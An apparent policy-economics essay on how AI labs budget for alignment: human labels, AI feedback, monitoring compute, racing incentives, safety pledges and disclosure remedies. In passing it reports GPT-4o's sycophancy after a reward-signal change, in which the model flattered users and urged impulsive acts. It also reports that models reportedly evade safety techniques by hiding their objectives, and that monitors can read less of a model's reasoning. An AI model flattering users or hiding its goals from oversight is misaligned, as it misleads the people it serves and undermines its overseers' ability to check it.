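Kaplan also argues that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, less than outsiders had generally assumed. But 机器之心 reports that he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Anthropic has responded to better algorithms by buying many more operations, so greater efficiency has not reduced compute's share of costs so far.

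The case for a falling share is stronger over the next few years, at least for human labels' share of total spending. It rests on large measured price gaps and current growth rates, while the case for a rising share depends on low substitutability, which nobody has measured for labels. The share could still rise later. *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, by Lashkari, Li and colleagues, models companies that automate computer vision work as compute gets cheaper. In its projections, the elasticity of substitution (σ) starts above 1 and falls below it, so labour's share first shrinks and then recovers. Labeling could follow the same path if models take over the easy judgments first and leave people with those that are hard to automate.

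### Labels and the whole alignment budget

A developer's alignment budget includes human labels, compute for AI feedback, testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and the pay of the researchers who run all of this. Replacing a human label with an AI-generated one lowers spending on human labels and raises spending on compute.

In the hypothetical budget below, which leaves out researchers' pay, labels fall from 4% of total costs to 1%, while alignment as a whole rises from 8% to 15%.

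| Spending, in millions of dollars | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels for alignment | 4 | 10 |
| AI feedback for alignment | 1 | 40 |
| Testing | 2 | 50 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 50 |
| Everything else | 92 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

Monitoring is the alignment cost most likely to keep up with compute, because it grows with use. A developer buys a label once, however many people later use the model. A monitor that reads everything an agent does has to run whenever the agent runs, and if it costs 5 cents per dollar spent running the agent, that ratio holds at any scale. Monitors may also have to improve. OpenAI has found that as pretraining improves, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Kaplan answers that developers can build stronger monitors from the stronger pretrained models, and those would probably cost more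 to run.

Some alignment costs involve hardly any purchases. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and give more attention to alignment research and to protecting its models from theft. Such a delay raises alignment's share of the company's effort, and Leike would count the lost time as an alignment tax, but it would not appear in any vendor's revenue.

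Outsiders can't easily tell whether the whole alignment budget is growing as a share of costs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee their agents. Regular reports of the compute used for alignment training, testing and monitoring would answer much of the question. They would also need to include spending on labels and salaries. Otherwise, a developer that replaced people with AI feedback would seem more committed to alignment when it had only moved spending from people to compute.

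### Why a small share can have a large marginal value

When a budget is split optimally, the last dollar spent on each input buys the same improvement, whether that input takes 50% of the budget or 1%. If a developer underspends on an input with few substitutes, the next dollar spent on it can buy far more improvement than a dollar spent on anything else.

With a σ of 0.5, the quality formula simplifies to

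Q = 1/(α/H + (1 − α)/C)

Suppose α is 0.01, both inputs cost $1 a unit, and the developer has $100. The best split is about $9 for labels and $91 for compute, which gives a quality of 83. Cutting spending on labels by nine-tenths, or about $8, lowers quality to 46. Taking the same $8 from compute lowers it only to 76.

After the cut, labels account for 1% of spending, and another dollar spent on them adds 100 times as much quality as another dollar spent on compute. With a σ of 2 and the same starting split, another dollar spent on labels would add only about three times as much. Economists call an input that limits total output, as labels do in the first case, a weak link. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that weak links restrain the growth AI can bring to an economy.

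Human feedback on rare or dangerous situations could be a weak link in alignment, since general labels and extra compute both do little to make up for a shortage of it. Readers could not detect this problem from the cost share, because a developer with an α of 0.0001 would also spend about 1% on labels, and 1% would be the right amount for that developer.

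## What the trade-off means for the incentives of AI labs

An AI lab can underspend on feedback about rare or dangerous situations without losing much money, because people outside the lab may bear most of the harm. When the private value of feedback (what it earns the lab) differs from its social value (what it is worth to everyone, including the lab), the budget that is best for the lab is not the best one for society.

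### Who gets the benefit

Suppose that spending x million dollars on some kind of feedback produces benefits worth 20√x million dollars, and that the lab earns a share k of them. Another dollar of feedback then produces 10/√x dollars of benefit. If everybody's benefits count, spending should continue until that figure falls to one dollar, at x = 100. The lab stops when its own share falls to one dollar:

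10k/√x = 1, so x = 100k²

The values of k below are invented.

| What the feedback improves | Lab's share of the benefit (k) | Lab's spending | Best spending for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in paid office work | 0.9 | $81 million | $100 million |
| Conduct in rare, severe cases | 0.2 | $4 million | $100 million |
| Appeal to customers of similar products | 1.5 | $225 million | $100 million |

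A lab that earns a fifth of the benefit buys only a twenty-fifth of the best amount. The share is squared because the benefit formula contains a square root. Another formula would change the exact numbers, but a lab with a smaller share would still buy less. The share can exceed 1 because a lab that gives its chatbot a more pleasant manner may win customers who were almost as happy with a competitor. Its revenue then rises by more than its customers gain, and the competitor bears the difference.

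Labs are therefore likely to overspend on feedback that helps their models win comparisons, such as ratings of tone and layout. They probably also duplicate each other's purchases of professional skill data, since several companies pay specialists to write similar tasks. They are likely to underspend on feedback that prevents harm to people who are not their customers, as in a fraud or a biological attack, and harm that nobody can trace to a particular model. They are also likely to spend too little on honesty that nobody can check, because customers cannot pay extra for a quality they cannot see.

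Labs may spend too much on some kinds of safety feedback. A harmful answer can embarrass the lab if a user posts a screenshot of it, while an unnecessary refusal mostly hurts the person who asked. A lab worried about bad press can therefore buy too many labels that train its model to refuse.

### User ratings and GPT-4o

ChatGPT's users give OpenAI one kind of feedback almost for free by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The service had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one user in a thousand had rated one reply a week, OpenAI would have received 500,000 labels a week. Buying that many at the prices Lambert gives for paid comparisons would cost at least $500,000.

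OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on these thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed the use of memory and added fresher data. OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, and the weight on each one shapes the finished model. It believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

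A small added weight can be enough to reverse which answer wins. Say that a user describes a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

candid: 0.7 − 0.2w

flattering: 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering reply wins once w exceeds one third. Neither signal has become less accurate, so a developer who tested each separately might notice nothing wrong.

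OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. The small number of users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it chose the users' verdict over the testers'. It finished the rollout on April 25, changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the old version the next day.

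The speed of the reversal is evidence against greed as the whole explanation. Flattery this obvious was bad for OpenAI as well as its users, so the company had misjudged its own interest. Its release rules fit the prediction about private value better. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for made-up facts and deception were mainly used to track progress. OpenAI promised to let such problems block future launches, even when user trials look good. Milder flattery that customers enjoyed and nobody complained about would have been much harder to catch under the old rules and more profitable to keep.

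### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to study how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never delivered the 20%. They said leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though its use never came near the promised amount. A second-hand summary of a later New Yorker investigation, daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%. OpenAI maintained in a 2024 letter to US senators that the pledge covered safety work in general, not only this team. It has not published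 figures that would show whether it kept the pledge.

The terms were also vague. According to Quartz, one source said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. Because compute grows so quickly, it matters even more whether the percentage applies to the compute secured in 2023 or to each year's compute. Suppose the compute secured in 2023 was 100 units, about a year's use, and use then tripled each year. OpenAI would have used 4,000 units over the four years. A fifth of the original 100 is 20 units, or 0.5% of the total, while a fifth of each year's compute adds up to 800 units. A lab could have kept a promise based on 2023 compute in full while alignment's share of its compute shrank to almost nothing.

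Labs face the most direct conflict between private and social value when they allocate chips, since a processor running an alignment experiment cannot also serve customers or improve the next product. When chips run short, a lab can easily abandon a pledge of compute for alignment research if the pledge has no schedule, no auditor and no defined total to measure it against.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's published estimate that safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute between July 13 and July 20. The estimate covers only one week at one company, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work. It is a share of research compute only, so it cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%.

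### Copying a rival's feedback

A lab also loses part of the benefit of its feedback when competitors train on its model's answers. In 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by paying less than $500 for an OpenAI model to write 52,000 example answers, then less than $100 to tune Meta's smallest LLaMA model on them. By the earlier estimate, the human work behind InstructGPT cost several hundred times as much. Alpaca was not as good as the OpenAI model, and Gudibande and colleagues found that such imitation copied style much better than knowledge. But two years later, the examples in s1 and LIMO passed on considerable mathematical skill.

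By 2026 copying had become a commercial dispute, with Anthropic accusing MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service, and that some outside experts believe much of this was copying. Revenue over those months was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), so these customers paid $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic therefore earns some money from copiers, but far less than it would lose if their models took its main customers.

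In the formula above, if copying halves a lab's share of the benefit, the lab cuts its spending to a quarter. The loss is probably largest for feedback that customers reward, because copiers collect answers to the programming and office tasks they want to sell. They have little reason to collect thousands of answers to people in a mental health crisis, so their models can end up with much of the original model's skill but little of its careful conduct.

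Leaks can also help the public. If a competitor copies honest behaviour or a published safety method, more people benefit from work that one company paid for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" that assumes other companies will adopt published safety methods and match practices that attract good staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and writes that those companies then take more interest in those practices. The evidence is his own account, but the hiring advantage gives a lab a private reason to pay for something its competitors will copy.

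### Two labs in a race

A lab that spends time or compute on alignment may also let a rival build powerful AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this risk. Each lab has a capability level and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The lab with the highest value of capability minus safety builds powerful AI first, and its AI is safe with probability s. A lab values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e, for enmity, measures how much the lab minds losing.

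Take two labs that know each other's capabilities, with lab A ahead of lab B by 0.2 and e at 0.5. Suppose A plans a safety level of 0.6. B can win by choosing just under 0.4, which is worth about 0.4 to B. Letting A win is worth only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so B cuts its safety and overtakes. If A plans 0.4 instead, B can win only by going below 0.2, and letting A win is also worth 0.2. B then gains nothing by cutting further. The highest safety level A can sustain is therefore

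s = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. Here it is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Both labs would be better off if A could be completely safe, since A's outcome would be worth 1 instead of 0.4 and B's 0.5 instead of 0.2. Neither can get there alone, because B would overtake any leader that slowed down that much.

Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise safety to 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams increases the danger and, more surprisingly, that letting teams know how capable the others are can increase it too. A lab that sees a close rival can tell how much caution it would have to give up to stay ahead.

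The leads in the actual race are short. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" when US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic had earlier dropped its pledge to stop training if capability far outran safety. Semafor reports that one executive, reasoning like lab A in the example, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

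*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats the problem as one of trust between companies that could all gain from restraint. A lab is more likely to cooperate if it expects others to, if it shares in their success, and if it would lose little if one of them cheated. In the two-lab example, sharing profits would lower e, and lab A could choose complete safety if e were 0.2.

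Cheaper compute can make a race between AI labs safer or more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers that divide their spending between performance and safety, and calculates what each would do at different compute prices. When the developers were evenly matched, a higher price improved safety only if performance grew faster with spending than safety did. Subsidizing a developer that took safety much more seriously than its rivals usually helped, but subsidizing one that was only somewhat more cautious often did harm, apparently because it made the race closer. These results are calculated from a model, and nobody has measured whether performance or safety grows faster with spending at a real lab.

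Labs can also get extra compute for safety work by taking it from capability research or from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. In the paper's model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, using customers' compute for early safety work cuts it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also slows capability research. But the model has only one lab and a regulator. With several labs, customers who got slower service could move to a competitor, so a single lab would lose more revenue from this policy than the model implies.

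### The case that alignment sells

Many people in the industry are pessimistic about these incentives. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), insiders say the race between labs may be impossible to reconcile with safety. A good argument against this view starts from the fact that customers paid for alignment from the beginning. InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3 when tested on customers' own prompts, and the measured alignment tax was small after OpenAI's remedy.

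Failures are also becoming more expensive for the companies responsible. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst argues that an agent with access to real systems can do more damage than a chatbot, and that the consequences for investors could include legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. Losing that trust would quickly hurt Anthropic's finances. According to Fried, its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion, and many customers pay by usage without a multi-year commitment. Its computing contracts, however, require minimum payments no matter how little capacity it uses.

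A lab has strong reasons to buy feedback that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files or misreporting test results. Its reasons to prevent harm to outsiders are much weaker. A bank will notice if its agent loses money, but may never learn that the same model helped a stranger commit fraud elsewhere.

AI labs also partly share a reputation. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic warned investors it could suffer from a serious safety incident at any frontier developer. If an accident at one company brings regulation or distrust on five, each company has less reason to prevent it than the industry as a whole does.

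Labs do sometimes accept visible disadvantages. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some frontier training and estimated that new safety monitoring would add about 20% to compute. A competitor without such monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less compute (1 − 1/1.2). Under the racing models, a company would not take on this overhead voluntarily unless it expected the monitoring to protect its own systems or expected its rivals to follow.

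### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic advertises its caution, and its share offering forced it to describe how that caution could hurt its business. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can choose most of the board. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that the directors' duties may conflict with financial performance, and that safety measures may slow capability gains relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, EconoTimes reports.

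Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also reports Anthropic as saying that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Such a decline would weaken even a well-meaning lab's case for buying more feedback, because the lab could not tell what the feedback had achieved.

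In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal business as possible. He reads its core business plan as having models build their successors. He thinks Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

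Amodei answers that the company has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. A month after the filing, he announced two unilateral steps: the pretraining delay and an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do the right thing, but he still considers its safety culture inadequate.

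The delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears. Amodei attributes it mainly to protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment, but EconoTimes reports that the prospectus cites only the risk of theft. A stolen model endangers the public and is also a huge loss to the company that trained it, so protection against theft, unlike most safety measures, largely pays for itself. No published source breaks down how many weeks were spent on security and how many on alignment.

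### Remedies

Disclosure would at least make promises like OpenAI's checkable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job, with its purpose and the chip hours it used, and publish totals by category. They concede that companies could cheat a basic version of this system, and estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean percentage points, the error would be as large as the entire share of research compute that Anthropic reported using for safety. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures.

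Compute logs would still leave out the money spent on labels and salaries, and spending is a poor measure of results. A company required to report its alignment budget can count ordinary quality control as alignment. It would be more useful for companies to publish what kinds of situations the feedback covered and how the model then did on outside tests. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) calls for a second prospectus about the risks to people other than investors.

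Shared datasets address underspending more directly. If a set of expert judgments on rare crises costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of five labs, no lab will buy it alone, even though it is worth $20 million to them together. If they split the cost equally, each pays $2 million. Sharing has worked for ordinary feedback. For example, Google's researchers tested AI labels on conversations that Anthropic had collected. Judgments of dangerous requests are harder to share because the examples may be dangerous, and any public test set can leak into training. Shared tests and grading criteria, with restricted access to the hostile prompts, would probably stay useful longer than shared comparisons between old models' answers.

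Liability gives a lab more financial reason to prevent harm to others. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. If such suits succeed, feedback on how models talk to teenagers will become a better investment.

Liability gives AI labs too little incentive to prevent the worst harms, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose better feedback data lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in ten thousand. That reduction is worth $1 billion to society, but it saves a company worth $1 trillion at most $100 million. Insurance may not close the gap, since Anthropic warns in its filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier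 Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's support for keeping existing liability and adding regulation, and agrees that liability is vital but insufficient alone.

AI regulation often uses training compute as a starting point because it is easier to measure than danger. California's frontier AI law, for example, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. As training methods improve, capable models can stay below such a threshold, and according to Kaplan's figures, most Claude models released in 2026 did.

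A rule that exempted models based only on their training compute would change what labs buy. Human labels add almost nothing to the compute count, whether they teach honesty or skill at drafting contracts. A long alignment run adds to it just as a capability run does. A lab slightly below the threshold could therefore buy more expert-written tasks to make its model more capable and cut back on alignment training to stay exempt. Exempting alignment runs would give labs a reason to relabel other training as alignment. A threshold based on tested capabilities, or on a lab's total research spending, would avoid penalising alignment compute.
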